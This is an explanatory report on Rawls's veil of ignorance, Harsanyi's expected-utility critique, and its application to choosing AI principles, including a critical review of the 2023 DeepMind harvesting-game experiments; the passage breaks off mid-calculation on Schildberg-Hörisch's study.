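# Choosing AI principles behind a veil of ignorance, and the critique of the unencumbered self

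## The veil of ignorance and the proposal to use it for AI

A veil of ignorance is a condition under which people choose principles without knowing facts that would let them favour themselves. Political philosophers have mainly used the idea to work out what a just society would look like. Some have since proposed using it to choose the principles an AI system should follow when the people it affects disagree about what is good. In a 2023 experiment that used a simple version of the veil, most participants chose to have an AI help the worst-off.

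### The original position

The American philosopher John Rawls (1971) named the veil of ignorance and gave it its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice*. He wanted to renew the social contract tradition of Locke, Rousseau and Kant, which judges a political arrangement by whether free people would agree to it. Rawls's contract settles principles of justice rather than setting up a government. The principles apply to the "basic structure" of society: the constitution, the economic system, the family and the other large institutions that shape what a person can expect from life. Rawls imagines the parties agreeing on these principles behind a veil of ignorance, in a hypothetical meeting called the original position. The meeting never has to take place, because a person enters the original position by arguing for principles under the restrictions that bind the parties.

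The reason for the restrictions is clearest in a contract without them, such as Locke's, where the parties know everything about themselves, including their sex, wealth and religion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry, the likely result is a constitutional monarchy in which a small class of propertied white men hold the political rights, because people in a strong bargaining position can extract terms from people in a weak one. Rawls makes a similar point about taxes. A man who knows he is rich may find it rational to propose that welfare taxes be considered unjust, and a man who knows he is poor will most likely propose the opposite. If neither knows how wealthy he is, neither can tailor the principle to his wealth.

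The parties are rational in roughly the economist's sense, meaning that they take effective means to their ends and keep their preferences consistent. They are also mutually disinterested. In the meeting, each tries to advance their own aims and takes no interest in the others' aims. This does not make them egoists, because their aims may include devotion to a child, a church or a cause, though they do not know which. Rawls at first suggested thinking of them as heads of families who care about their descendants. In his later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they became more like trustees, each acting for a citizen whose interests the trustee may not trade away for anyone else's.

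The parties behind the veil do not know their class, social status, intelligence or strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's fuller list also includes race, gender and religious convictions. Nor do they know their conception of the good, meaning their view of what makes a life worth living, including their faith, loyalties and aims, or whether they are cautious or inclined to take risks. Rawls also hides the particular circumstances of their society, such as its economic situation and level of culture, and the generation they belong to.

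The parties still have general knowledge of economics, politics and human psychology. They know that goods in their society are moderately scarce and that its members have different plans of life, and so make conflicting claims. They therefore know that people have religions and attachments and often refuse to give them up, but not whether they themselves have any particular one.

Rawls acknowledged that the conception of the good is the most controversial thing the veil hides. The veil hides it because people's aims, like their incomes, set them at odds, and a principle should not win because it suits one faith or way of life. In this report, a full veil is one that hides both a person's place in society and their conception of the good. The 2023 experiments used a position-only veil, which hid only the place a participant would occupy in the task, so participants still knew what they believed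 and whom they loved.

The parties do not know their own aims, so Rawls has them choose using a list of primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan of life: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The last item covers features of institutions, above all equal citizenship, that let people feel that others respect their standing and that their aims are worth pursuing. A party who might turn out to be a monk or a stockbroker has reason to secure freedom of conscience and some income. The parties assume that they want more of these goods rather than less. Since they feel no envy, each cares about the size of their own share and not about whether others have more.

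In later writings Rawls gave a second justification for the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the parties also want to develop two capacities that all citizens share, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. The word "revise" implies that a person can step back from any given aim and replace it, an idea that communitarians attack.

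The parties in the original position do not bargain, because nobody knows what they have to bargain with. They work through a list of conceptions of justice taken from the history of philosophy, compare them in pairs and must agree unanimously on one. Candidates must meet certain formal conditions, including generality and publicity. Generality means that a principle may contain no proper names and no description rigged to pick out a particular individual. Publicity means that everyone in the society will know the principles and can appeal to them. Rawls acknowledges that any argument of this kind is relative to the list, and would have to change if the list included other options.

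### Maximin and average utility

Rawls expects the parties to choose two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last requirement is the difference principle. The worst-off principle in the AI experiments, which instructs the AI to help the most disadvantaged, derives from the difference principle but is much narrower.

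The reasoning relies on a rule for decisions under uncertainty called maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose a society has *n* positions, and let gᵢ(a) be the share of primary goods that arrangement *a* gives to position *i*. Maximin selects the arrangement *a* with the largest value of

min { g₁(a), g₂(a), …, gₙ(a) }.

The chooser looks at the lowest position under each arrangement and ignores everything above it.

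Maximin is a poor rule for ordinary life, and Rawls agreed. One of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, offers a choice between a gamble that pays either 0 or *n* and a gamble that pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 1,000, a maximin chooser gives up a chance of 1,000 to guarantee at least a thousandth. Rawls holds that maximin becomes rational when three conditions are met: the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities; the maximin option secures a minimum so acceptable that she cares relatively little about anything above it; and the other options have possible outcomes she could not accept. He later said that the second and third conditions matter most.

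Rawls believes that all three conditions hold in the original position when the rival is utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce the greatest total or average well-being. A utilitarian society might take away some people's liberties if doing so increased well-being overall. The choice of principles is also final, and it sets the conditions for every later choice. Rawls's clearest example is freedom of conscience. He thinks that a person who would risk her right to practise her religion for the chance of a larger income does not take religious belief seriously. The parties therefore protect religious freedom, even though they don't know whether they are religious.

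Rawls also argues from what he calls the strains of commitment. The parties may agree only to principles they could willingly honour once the veil lifts, even from the worst position. He doubts that people at the bottom of a utilitarian society could accept lower prospects for the sake of people already better off.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the maximin argument mainly supports the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Maximin is not the rational rule in the original position if one of the alternatives guarantees basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum, and maximises average utility above that minimum. Rawls needs other arguments, including ones about reciprocity and self-respect, to justify the difference principle. Someone could therefore accept the original position and still decline to give the worst-off priority in the distribution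 of income, or of an AI system's help.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) accepted the veil of ignorance but rejected the maximin rule. He had used the same idea in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls's first article on the subject, to explain what makes a judgment a moral one. A capitalist who prefers capitalism because it keeps him wealthy expresses a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgment if he compared capitalism and socialism as though he had the same chance, 1/*n*, of taking the place of anyone in the society, from the best-off person to the worst-off.

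A rational chooser, on Harsanyi's view, maximises expected utility: she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Let uᵢ(a) be the utility of the person in position *i* under arrangement *a*. When every probability is 1/*n*, the expected utility of *a* is

(1/n)·u₁(a) + (1/n)·u₂(a) + … + (1/n)·uₙ(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ(a),

and this is the average utility of the society. A self-interested chooser behind this veil therefore picks the arrangement with the highest average.

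Maximin and Harsanyi's rule can favor different arrangements. Suppose one arrangement gives three people 4, 5 and 6 units, and another gives them 2, 9 and 13. This example ignores that Rawls counts primary goods and Harsanyi counts utility. Maximin selects the first arrangement because its worst-off person gets 4 units rather than 2. Harsanyi's rule selects the second because its average is 8 rather than 5.

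Harsanyi argues against maximin largely through examples. In one, someone in New York must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but taking the Chicago job means flying, with a small risk of dying in a crash. Under maximin, the person must stay in New York however small the risk and however good the job. Harsanyi uses another example against the difference principle. A doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life from the drug. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient would get the drug because he is the less fortunate of the two, but Harsanyi thinks it is common sense to treat the otherwise healthy patient.

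Rawls objected to using probabilities with no evidence behind them, but Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using them. If a person must choose between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, her choice shows which result she treats as having at least an even chance. By the same reasoning, a maximin chooser acts as if she were certain, or nearly certain, to end up in the worst position, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that. He adds that the equal chances can express the moral idea that everyone's interests have the same weight, rather than an estimate of probability.

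Neither side wins this argument outright. The Chicago flight is a weak analogy for a single, irreversible choice that covers a whole life; even people who enjoy risk buy insurance against ruin. The pneumonia case is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a willingness to gamble, only on a scarce good that helps one person far more than another. Harsanyi grants that maximin gives sensible results where its recommendations roughly match those of expected utility. Much then depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. An instruction to an AI system about whom to help can be rewritten, and the help may be minor, in which case the conditions supposed to make maximin rational are largely missing. If the system controls access to medicine, the stakes are grave enough, but then the pneumonia objection applies too.

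The two veils also differ in what they conceal. Harsanyi's chooser may know everyone's circumstances and desires, but not which person he will be. He has to judge each life by the tastes of the person who lives it, so a diet rich in fish is good for students in a dormitory who like fish and bad for those who don't, whatever he thinks of it himself. He can therefore know about people's attachments, but he treats them only as facts about utility. Rawls deliberately hides attachments from his choosers. Many desires in a segregated society are racist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that a chooser who counts all desires as they stand will build that prejudice into the principles.

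### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls says that the description of the original position only gathers together conditions on moral argument that people already accept, or would accept after reflection. This is his reply to the objection that an agreement nobody made seems to bind nobody. The description must also pass a test that starts from considered judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry summarizes these as judgments people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls's examples are the convictions that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust.

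One then compares such judgments with the principles that the original position yields. Where they conflict, one can either redescribe the original position or withdraw the judgment. Rawls calls it reflective equilibrium when, after enough of these adjustments, principles and judgments agree. The equilibrium is provisional, since a new case or argument may upset it. In the wide version, which Rawls endorses, a person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant background theories. Nobody completes that task, which is far more demanding than reflective endorsement, the 2023 experimenters' measure of whether people repeat their choice once they know it would disadvantage them.

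The veil itself is therefore open to revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions theories of personal identity among the background theories that can bear on Rawls's contract. If a good theory of personal identity shows that people cannot be separated from their attachments as the full veil requires, Rawls's own method gives a reason to revise the veil.

### Gabriel's proposal for AI

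Alignment is the task of making powerful AI systems act in accordance with human values. The technical part is building a system that reliably follows a given set of values, and the normative part is deciding which values those should be. Iason Gabriel, working at the AI company DeepMind, applied the veil of ignorance to the normative part in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020).

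Gabriel first considers simpler targets. A system that follows instructions to the letter may harm the people it serves, as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. A system that satisfies the preferences people reveal in their behaviour will serve malicious preferences along with decent ones, and it will give too little to people who have learned from hardship to expect little. Even knowing people's real interests does not settle what to do when those interests conflict. Gabriel concludes that AI should follow principles, which can combine respect for what people ask with limits on what a system may do to them. This leaves the question of whose principles AI should follow.

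Gabriel thinks that trying to discover the true morality and build it into AI is unlikely to work, because every major theory either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even if someone did find the true theory, people hold a variety of reasonable and conflicting beliefs about value, a condition Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism, and evidence and argument would probably not persuade everyone. Building AI on a single doctrine would then impose it on everyone who rejects it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. The task is therefore to find fair principles for AI that people could accept while continuing to disagree about morality at large.

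This argument's moral premise, which Gabriel states openly, is that people are free and equal and that nobody should simply impose values on others. A person who is certain of a religious or political truth may not accept that fairness between believers and unbelievers comes first. The proposal is neutral between many moral views, but it cannot be neutral about whether such fairness comes first.

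Gabriel describes three routes to fair principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate. They have wide support and can be justified within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, though support is firmer for rights against violence than for positive claims to goods and services. Existing codes of AI ethics are weaker evidence of consensus. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but also disagreement about what those words require and little participation from Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America.

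Another route is social choice, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. Kenneth Arrow and others proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking can satisfy a short list of mild conditions. Voting and public discussion remain possible, and they can give principles a legitimacy that a thought experiment cannot. But someone still has to decide who votes and what they vote on.

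The remaining route is the veil of ignorance. Gabriel asks which principles people would choose for AI if they knew neither who they were nor what they believed. This full veil hides their moral and religious outlook as well as their social position. The answer should vary with the technology, because a personal assistant, a company's product and a system that helps to run schools or hospitals call for different rules. Some principles would probably apply to all of them. People behind the veil would want AI to be safe, with little risk of accident or misuse, and they would rule out actions that benefit nobody. Gabriel expects, "somewhat more tentatively", that they would value opportunities for human control, partly for safety and partly because they would know they have lives of their own to lead.

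Finally, people who did not know their wealth or standing might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose by it. They would then lean towards principles that favour equality or give priority to the worse-off. A strong version would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. If this applied globally, no system would count as aligned until it had benefited the world's poorest people.

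Gabriel words these claims as predictions, and the paper contains no experiment or calculation like Harsanyi's to support them. Harsanyi disputes the step from disliking large gaps to putting the worst-off first. Safety is the easiest of the principles to accept because, like a primary good, it is necessary for almost any plan of life.

Gabriel introduces all three routes by saying that people will continue to hold different values and need not set them aside. This is also in tension with the veil, which requires people to set their values aside while they choose. One can reply that they get their values back afterwards and only give up using them as premises. How much they lose by this depends on whether people can reason well about what matters without relying on the values they already hold.

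Communitarian critics of Rawls, including Michael Sandel, argue that a veil that hides people's identities, attachments and communities removes the sources of their values, so the principles chosen behind it will be thin and may represent nobody. Whether this objection rules out using a veil to choose principles for AI depends on what the veil hides, which options it leaves open, how people reason behind it and whether they still endorse the result afterwards.

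## How the experiments work and what people chose

Gabriel predicted in 2020 that people behind a veil of ignorance would lean towards AI principles that favour the worse-off. A team from DeepMind and the University of Oxford that included Gabriel later tested a version of that prediction. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online experiments in which 2,508 participants each chose a principle for an AI assistant in a game about harvesting trees.

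Weidinger and colleagues wanted an alternative to two common ways of deciding how AI should behave. One is to collect moral intuitions, as the Moral Machine project did by surveying large numbers of people online about dilemmas facing self-driving cars. But intuitions conflict, and some are prejudices. The other is to start from a moral theory such as utilitarianism, but Gabriel objects to imposing a single doctrine. The team also preferred to ask about principles rather than individual cases, because the public can read and dispute a one-sentence principle far more easily than a dataset of thousands of verdicts.

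### The harvesting task

A participant in the first study joined through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. She read that she belonged to a group of four people, each with a field of trees to harvest, and that an AI assistant would help the group. The fields ranged from very sparse to very dense. She would earn a bonus that grew with every tree harvested in her field, whether she or the AI collected it. In this version she did no harvesting herself; she read a description of the task and later saw the results as a bar chart.

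She then learned that the software had picked her at random to choose the principle the AI would follow, and that the others would never find out who had chosen. Without this anonymity, a participant might have picked the more generous option to look good to the group.

Participants chose between two principles. Under the worst-off principle, the AI would "Collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged", with the qualification on the label that this meant "at the start of the round". Under the maximising principle, the AI would "Collect as many trees as possible". Beside each label, a bar chart showed what every group member would end up with. The maximising principle favoured people who were already doing well, because the AI could gather more trees in a dense field than in a sparse one.

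As an invented example, suppose the four fields yield 2, 4, 10 and 12 trees without help, and the AI can add either 2 trees to each of the two sparse fields or 5 trees to each of the two dense ones. The worst-off principle produces harvests of 4, 6, 10 and 12, and the maximising principle produces 2, 4, 15 and 17. A participant who thinks she is equally likely to get any of the fields can expect 8 trees on average under the worst-off principle and 9.5 under the maximising principle. Harsanyi's chooser, who cares about the average, would pick the maximising principle. A maximin chooser would pick the worst-off principle, because its lowest harvest is 4 rather than 2. The experiment therefore tests Rawls's prediction against Harsanyi's, and participants who choose the worst-off principle behind the veil lower the bonus they can expect.

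The worst-off principle was somewhat milder than maximin, which puts the single worst-off person before everyone else. Weidinger and colleagues describe it as maximising the minimum outcome, but the label refers to "players" in the plural, and in the real-time version of the game the AI worked mainly in the two sparser fields. Half the group gained under either principle, so a participant who chose the worst-off principle was helping the less fortunate half.

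Before choosing, each participant answered two comprehension questions by matching the principles to examples of how the AI might divide its help. Each correct answer earned £0.25. The researchers dropped anyone who got either question wrong, which removed 407 of the 2,508 people across the five studies, or about 16%. Dropping participants can bias the results if it removes different kinds of people from the groups being compared. That is unlikely here, because everyone took the test before learning which field they had.

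The software had randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions, and a separate random draw decided who got which field. Participants in the control condition learned their field before choosing a principle, while those in the veil condition learned it afterwards. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in politics, generosity, age and everything else, so a difference in their choices larger than chance would produce must come from whether they knew their fields when they chose.

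After the round, the participant saw the harvests and explained her choice in her own words. The software then drew a field for another, imaginary round and asked which principle she would want now that she knew her place. This question tested reflective endorsement. Last, she filled in a questionnaire about her attitude to risk, her politics, her age range and her gender. The session took about 11 minutes.

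The other three members of her group were bots, which the researchers revealed only at the end. This deception let them study each participant separately while she believed that her choice would affect real people. They also paid everyone the full harvesting bonus of £1.50, whatever they had chosen, so that nobody lost money by being generous to a bot. Participants did not know this when they chose, so the incentive was real to anyone who believed the instructions.

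Some participants may not have believed that their partners were human. All of them had completed at least 200 earlier studies on Prolific, with an approval rate of 95% or more, and people with that much experience may well suspect bots. The fourth study offers some reassurance, because participants were told the truth about the bots and the veil still had an effect.

The stakes were also very small. At worst, a participant would miss part of a £1.50 bonus, whereas Rawls defended maximin for choices in which some outcomes would be intolerable. Participants who chose the worst-off principle were therefore probably not protecting themselves against ruin. Participants also mentioned fairness more often in their explanations when they had chosen behind the veil, which supports this interpretation.

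### Five versions of the experiment

The researchers tried out the basic procedure with 239 participants in the first study and repeated it with 890 in the second. They preregistered the second study, which means they filed their plan publicly in advance. This limits how far anyone can adjust the analysis to suit the results. They recruited more people than planned because, they explain, they had revised their estimate of how many they would need to test reflective endorsement.

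The third study, also preregistered, turned the description into a game that 891 participants played. Each used the keyboard to steer a blue figure around a grid and collect trees, which grew back after five seconds. Red figures worked in the other fields, and a beige figure, the AI assistant, could cross the boundaries that kept the other figures in their own fields. The red figures repeated movements recorded from earlier players of average skill.

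Participants in the third study watched 50-second videos of the AI following each principle, instead of seeing bar charts, and then had to match new videos to the right principle. About 21% failed this comprehension test, compared with 13% in each of the first two studies. The rest chose a principle and played for a minute. The study is valuable because it tests whether the result depends on reading a tidy chart. In practice, people are more likely to learn what an AI system does by watching it, although few systems' behaviour will be as easy to interpret as a figure walking towards one field or another.

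The fourth study used the basic procedure again, with 253 participants who were told that the other players were bots. An earlier experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch had found that people behind a veil gave the worst-off more priority when the choice affected others than when it affected only themselves. If concern for others explained the veil's whole effect, the effect should have disappeared when the other players were bots.

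In the fifth study, with 235 participants, the researchers replaced the verbal descriptions of the options with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". Participants still saw the bar charts, so they had the same information about who would get what, but they no longer saw the word "disadvantaged" or any other description of what the AI was trying to do.

### What people chose

An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 here means that the veil made people more likely to choose the worst-off principle. The 95% interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

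| Study | Recruited | Analysed | What was new | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 209 | First test | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | 776 | Larger, preregistered repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | 707 | Real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | 213 | Partners disclosed as bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | 196 | Principles labelled "A" and "B" | No significant effect (*P* = 0.21) |

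The veil had a statistically significant effect in the first four studies. The most striking figure, 9.3, is also among the least precise, since the true value could plausibly be below 3 or above 30. Small first studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Studies 2 and 3 are a better guide because they were much larger and preregistered. In both, the veil multiplied the odds by somewhat more than 2. The intervals for all four studies overlap, so the differences between them are weak evidence that the veil works better in one version than another.

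Study 4 barely reached significance, with a *P* value of 0.049 after correcting for multiple tests, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The *P* value is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the veil had no effect. Weidinger and colleagues were surprised to find any effect among people who knew they were playing with bots. Some participants may have acted fairly out of habit, even though nobody could benefit. Others may have wanted to protect their own bonus in case they drew a sparse field, which they had just as much reason to do when playing with bots.

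An odds ratio does not show what share of people chose each option. A ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of people behind the veil chose the worst-off principle if half of the control group did, but only about 46% if a quarter of the control group did. The published ratios also come from a statistical model that allows for the effect of a control participant's field on her choice, so nobody can convert them directly into percentages.

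Weidinger and colleagues state that a majority of participants behind the veil told the AI to help the least advantaged, but they give the main comparison as odds ratios rather than percentages. The closest available figures are in a company blog post, *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023). The text description of a chart there gives the likelihood of choosing the worst-off principle as almost 0.75 behind the veil and almost 0.25 in the control condition. It also describes the control bar as about half as tall as the other, which would put the control figure nearer 0.37. Likelihoods of 0.75 and 0.25 give an odds ratio of 9, close to the result of study 1, while 0.75 and 0.37 give about 5. The description is too inconsistent to establish either figure. It supports only the claim that a clear majority behind the veil chose the worst-off principle, while a sizeable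 minority preferred the larger harvest.

The control group is not a neutral baseline either. According to Gabriel and McKee, participants who knew their position tended to choose whichever principle benefited them most. People in sparse fields had a selfish reason to choose the worst-off principle, and people in dense fields had one to reject it. The odds ratios compare participants behind the veil with this mixed group, so they show that hiding people's fields changes what a group chooses, but not how the same people would have chosen as disinterested outsiders with no field of their own.

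The result of study 5 is harder to interpret. Weidinger and colleagues treat it as a limit on the effect, and suggest that people are less likely to reason effectively about morality when they see only a distribution, without a description of the principle behind it. That is plausible, since someone who sees only a row of bars and has never put the options into words may not notice that she faces a moral choice.

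The labels may also have influenced participants simply through their connotations. "Disadvantaged" suggests that the people concerned have been unlucky and deserve help, while the rival label mentions only trees, not the people who will receive them. If the wording prompted some participants to choose the worst-off principle, removing it would weaken the effect whether or not the change affected how well they reasoned. A further study could separate these explanations by describing both principles in plain words, such as sending the AI to the fields with the fewest trees or to the fields with the most.

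Another possibility is that the veil had an effect in study 5 but the study was too small to detect it. The upper end of study 4's interval is 12 times the lower end. If study 5, which was slightly smaller, was about as imprecise, an odds ratio of 2.6 would have come with an interval from about 0.75 to 9. That range includes 1, so an effect as large as the one in study 2 could easily have failed to reach significance. The result therefore doesn't show that the veil stops working without words, though it leaves no basis for claiming that the effect appeared in every version.

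In a popular account, Gabriel and McKee write that the preference for helping the disadvantaged emerged consistently across all five variations. This could be true of the preference itself, if most people behind the veil in study 5 also chose the worst-off principle, but the difference the veil made was not consistent. In *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost, Dolan (2023) wrongly says that the veil's effect was consistent across all five studies.

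The wording of the principles matters for any practical use of the method, because someone has to write them. If a majority for the worst-off depends on a phrase such as "most disadvantaged", the person who drafts the options has some control over the outcome. Hiding the choosers' own positions from them, or hiding the drafter's position, does not prevent this.

### What the veil hid and what it left in place

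The veil in these experiments hid only which of the four fields a participant would be given. Participants still knew their name, work, family, country, politics and religion, if they had one, and whether they liked taking risks. The researchers could therefore ask about politics and risk at the end of the session, questions that a party in Rawls's original position could not have answered.

This position-only veil is narrower than the one Gabriel proposed for AI, so the experiments do not test his full proposal. They support only the claim that people who keep all their beliefs will more often choose to help the worst-off when they do not know which principle will benefit them. It would be hard to test much more in a laboratory, because an experimenter can delay telling a participant which field she has but cannot make her forget that she is a Catholic or a mother.

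In some ways the participants were closer to Harsanyi's chooser than to Rawls's parties. They knew how many positions there were and how each principle would affect each position, and a comprehension test confirmed that they understood this. Unlike Rawls's parties, they also had a natural reason to treat every position as equally likely. Harsanyi's reasoning should be most persuasive under these conditions, but most participants still did not follow it.

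Earlier laboratory work used a similar veil. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes how the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five students choose a principle for distributing income before they knew the specific income distributions or which income class they would be assigned. The students had to discuss the principles and agree unanimously on one. This is closer to Rawls's meeting than the harvesting game, in which each participant chose alone for the whole group.

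Rawls thought that one person's choice could stand in for an agreement among all, because nothing distinguishes the parties behind a full veil, so an argument that convinces one will convince everyone. That reasoning does not apply to a veil that hides only people's positions, because the participants still had different beliefs and temperaments. They did not all choose the same principle, so the result was something like a vote, and the minority had not agreed to anything. Anyone who wants to set an AI's principles this way still needs a reason why the majority's choice should bind the rest.

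The veil in these experiments hid only people's positions, so nobody had to set aside their attachments in order to choose. The communitarian complaint that a veil strips people of their identities therefore does not fit this procedure. But the task gave participants very little reason to draw on those identities. The other players were strangers without names, faces or histories, and all that anyone could gain was trees, which counted towards a bonus. A participant who knew that her brother was in one of the dense fields would still have known it behind this veil, and might have chosen differently, but the experiments did not include any such case.

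### One task and two options

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task, which was about sharing out help, and only two principles. They recommend testing others, including "hybrid" principles that guarantee everyone a minimum before maximising, and rules of equality such as spending the same amount of time on each person. A participant who wanted equal help for everyone had to choose whichever of the two principles seemed less bad. Many people who chose the worst-off principle may have held a view like this, and the experiments can't distinguish them from people who believe the worst-off should come first.

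The researchers also want the method tried in areas such as healthcare, education and manufacturing, and with AI systems that differ in how capable they are. They also suggest varying who owns the AI. In the harvesting game it belonged to nobody, so no one had a prior claim on its help. A participant might feel less free to send it to the sparse fields if another player had paid for it. People also received their fields by lottery, so nobody had earned a dense one. In disputes over real resources, the better-off often argue that they worked for what they have, which players in the game could not argue about their fields.

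In real applications, it may also be unclear what a principle will do. Gabriel and McKee point out that the two principles had relatively clear effects in their game, whereas AI systems often operate under many rules with complicated side effects. The experimenters could show participants a bar chart of the results and exclude those who misread it. A public body choosing principles for a medical AI would have no such chart, or several conflicting ones, so people would be unsure of the principle's effects as well as their own position. The body would also have to decide who counts as worst-off. Tree density clearly ranks the four players in the game, but no single scale ranks a patient in constant pain against one who is likely to die young.

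All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, and the researchers call for tests elsewhere. In a joint statement that Dolan quotes, they note that previous veil experiments took place in India, Sweden and the United States. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), an interview for Nautilus, Weidinger and Gabriel described the work as a proof of concept with a relatively small number of people. They considered giving priority to the worst-off a good starting point for designing AI systems, but added that experiments like theirs cannot settle the principles on their own, because settling them requires "democratically legitimate avenues".

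## Why people chose as they did, and whether they stood by it

A participant behind the veil could choose the worst-off principle to protect her own bonus in case she drew a sparse field, or because she thought it right for the AI to help whoever had drawn one. If most people chose it as insurance, the result reflects their caution and could change with a less cautious group. If they chose it because it seemed fair, the result is closer to a moral judgment, which is a better basis for a system that other people have to live with. The two motives should also lead to different choices once the veil lifts, because a participant who learns that she has a dense field no longer needs insurance but still has a reason to keep a principle she thought fair.

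### The reasons participants gave

Weidinger and colleagues looked for participants' reasons in the explanations they wrote after the harvest. Two raters recorded whether each explanation appealed to "fairness, equality, or equitability". The raters saw no other information about the participants, including whether they had chosen behind the veil. A third rater settled disagreements, which were rare. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 across the five studies.

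Some answers revealed which condition the participant was in. One participant mentioned not knowing which kind of field they would get and added, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". This probably did little harm, since appeals to fairness are easy to spot.

Participants behind the veil appealed to fairness more often than the control group in four of the five studies, with odds ratios between 1.7 and 2.4. In study 4, where participants knew that the other players were bots, the difference was just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.06). According to Gabriel and McKee, people who had chosen without knowing their field often said it was right to help the worse-off, while people who knew their field talked much more about what they stood to gain.

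The researchers compared how well different factors predicted the choices people made behind the veil. They used Nagelkerke's R², which measures how much a factor improves a statistical model's fit to those choices, from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (perfect prediction). In study 1, the figure was 51.2% for appeals to fairness and 6.5% for attitude to risk. Political orientation predicted almost nothing, at 2.5% on a liberal–conservative scale and 1.0% on a left–right scale. The other studies showed similar patterns. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil leads people to think about fairness and doesn't just make them cautious.

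The gap between 51.2% and 6.5% is less decisive than it looks, because the two figures measure different kinds of thing. Participants reported their attitude to risk, a general trait, in a questionnaire, while the appeals to fairness come from their explanations of the very choices that the researchers were trying to predict. Suppose a restaurant asks its customers why they ordered what they did and how much they care about their health. Mentions of vegetables will predict who ordered the vegetable curry far better than their answers about health will, even if most of those customers ordered it for their health.

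Participants also explained their choices only after making them and seeing the harvests. "It was fairer" may be an accurate report of their motive, or a justification they thought of afterwards. It may also just describe the option, since the worst-off principle makes the harvests more equal and the raters counted any appeal to equality as an appeal to fairness. For the same reasons, it is unclear why people talked about fairness more behind the veil. The veil led more of them to choose the worst-off principle, and if people who choose that principle tend to call it fair, such talk would have increased whatever their motive.

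Two results suggest that participants who appealed to fairness were doing more than describing an even outcome. Behind the veil, participants appealed to fairness more often in study 2, where they believed they were playing with humans, than in study 4, where they knew they were playing with bots (odds ratio 1.7). The worst-off principle evened out the harvests in both studies, so the description would have fitted equally well in either. In study 5, which left out the verbal descriptions, participants still appealed to fairness more often behind the veil than without it (odds ratio 2.4), so they could not have taken the idea from a label about the disadvantaged.

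Study 5 also raises a problem for the researchers' explanation that the veil affects choices by making people think about fairness. If that is right, the two effects should appear together. But in study 5 the veil increased talk of fairness without significantly changing what people chose, while in study 4 it changed what people chose without significantly increasing talk of fairness. Both studies were small, and both results in study 4 were close to the threshold for significance, so the mismatch in that study may mean little. Still, the evidence that the veil makes people think about fairness is better than the evidence that this thinking produces their choices.

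In a statement quoted by Dolan, Weidinger and colleagues say that political beliefs made little difference to what participants considered fair. This has some bearing on the communitarian objection, because participants kept their political identities behind the veil. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that the method might help people with different politics agree. But the left and the right have little to disagree about in a game where fields of trees are assigned by lottery. Politics might matter much more if the question were whether a government's AI should prioritise benefit claims or tax enquiries.

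### Separating insurance from fairness

Another way to test whether people behind a veil are only insuring themselves is to remove everyone else and see whether their choices change. Schildberg-Hörisch did this with 167 students at the University of Mannheim (details are in an early version of the paper, Hörisch 2008, *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*).

The students decided how to split 12 points, worth a euro each, between two roles. Role A starts with all 12, and role B receives only half of whatever A gives up. If A transfers *t* euros, A keeps 12 − *t* and B gets *t*/2. The two end up equal, with 4 euros each, when *t* is 8. Someone with an even chance of being A or B can expect

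½(12 − *t*) + ½(*t*/2) = 6 − *t*/4.

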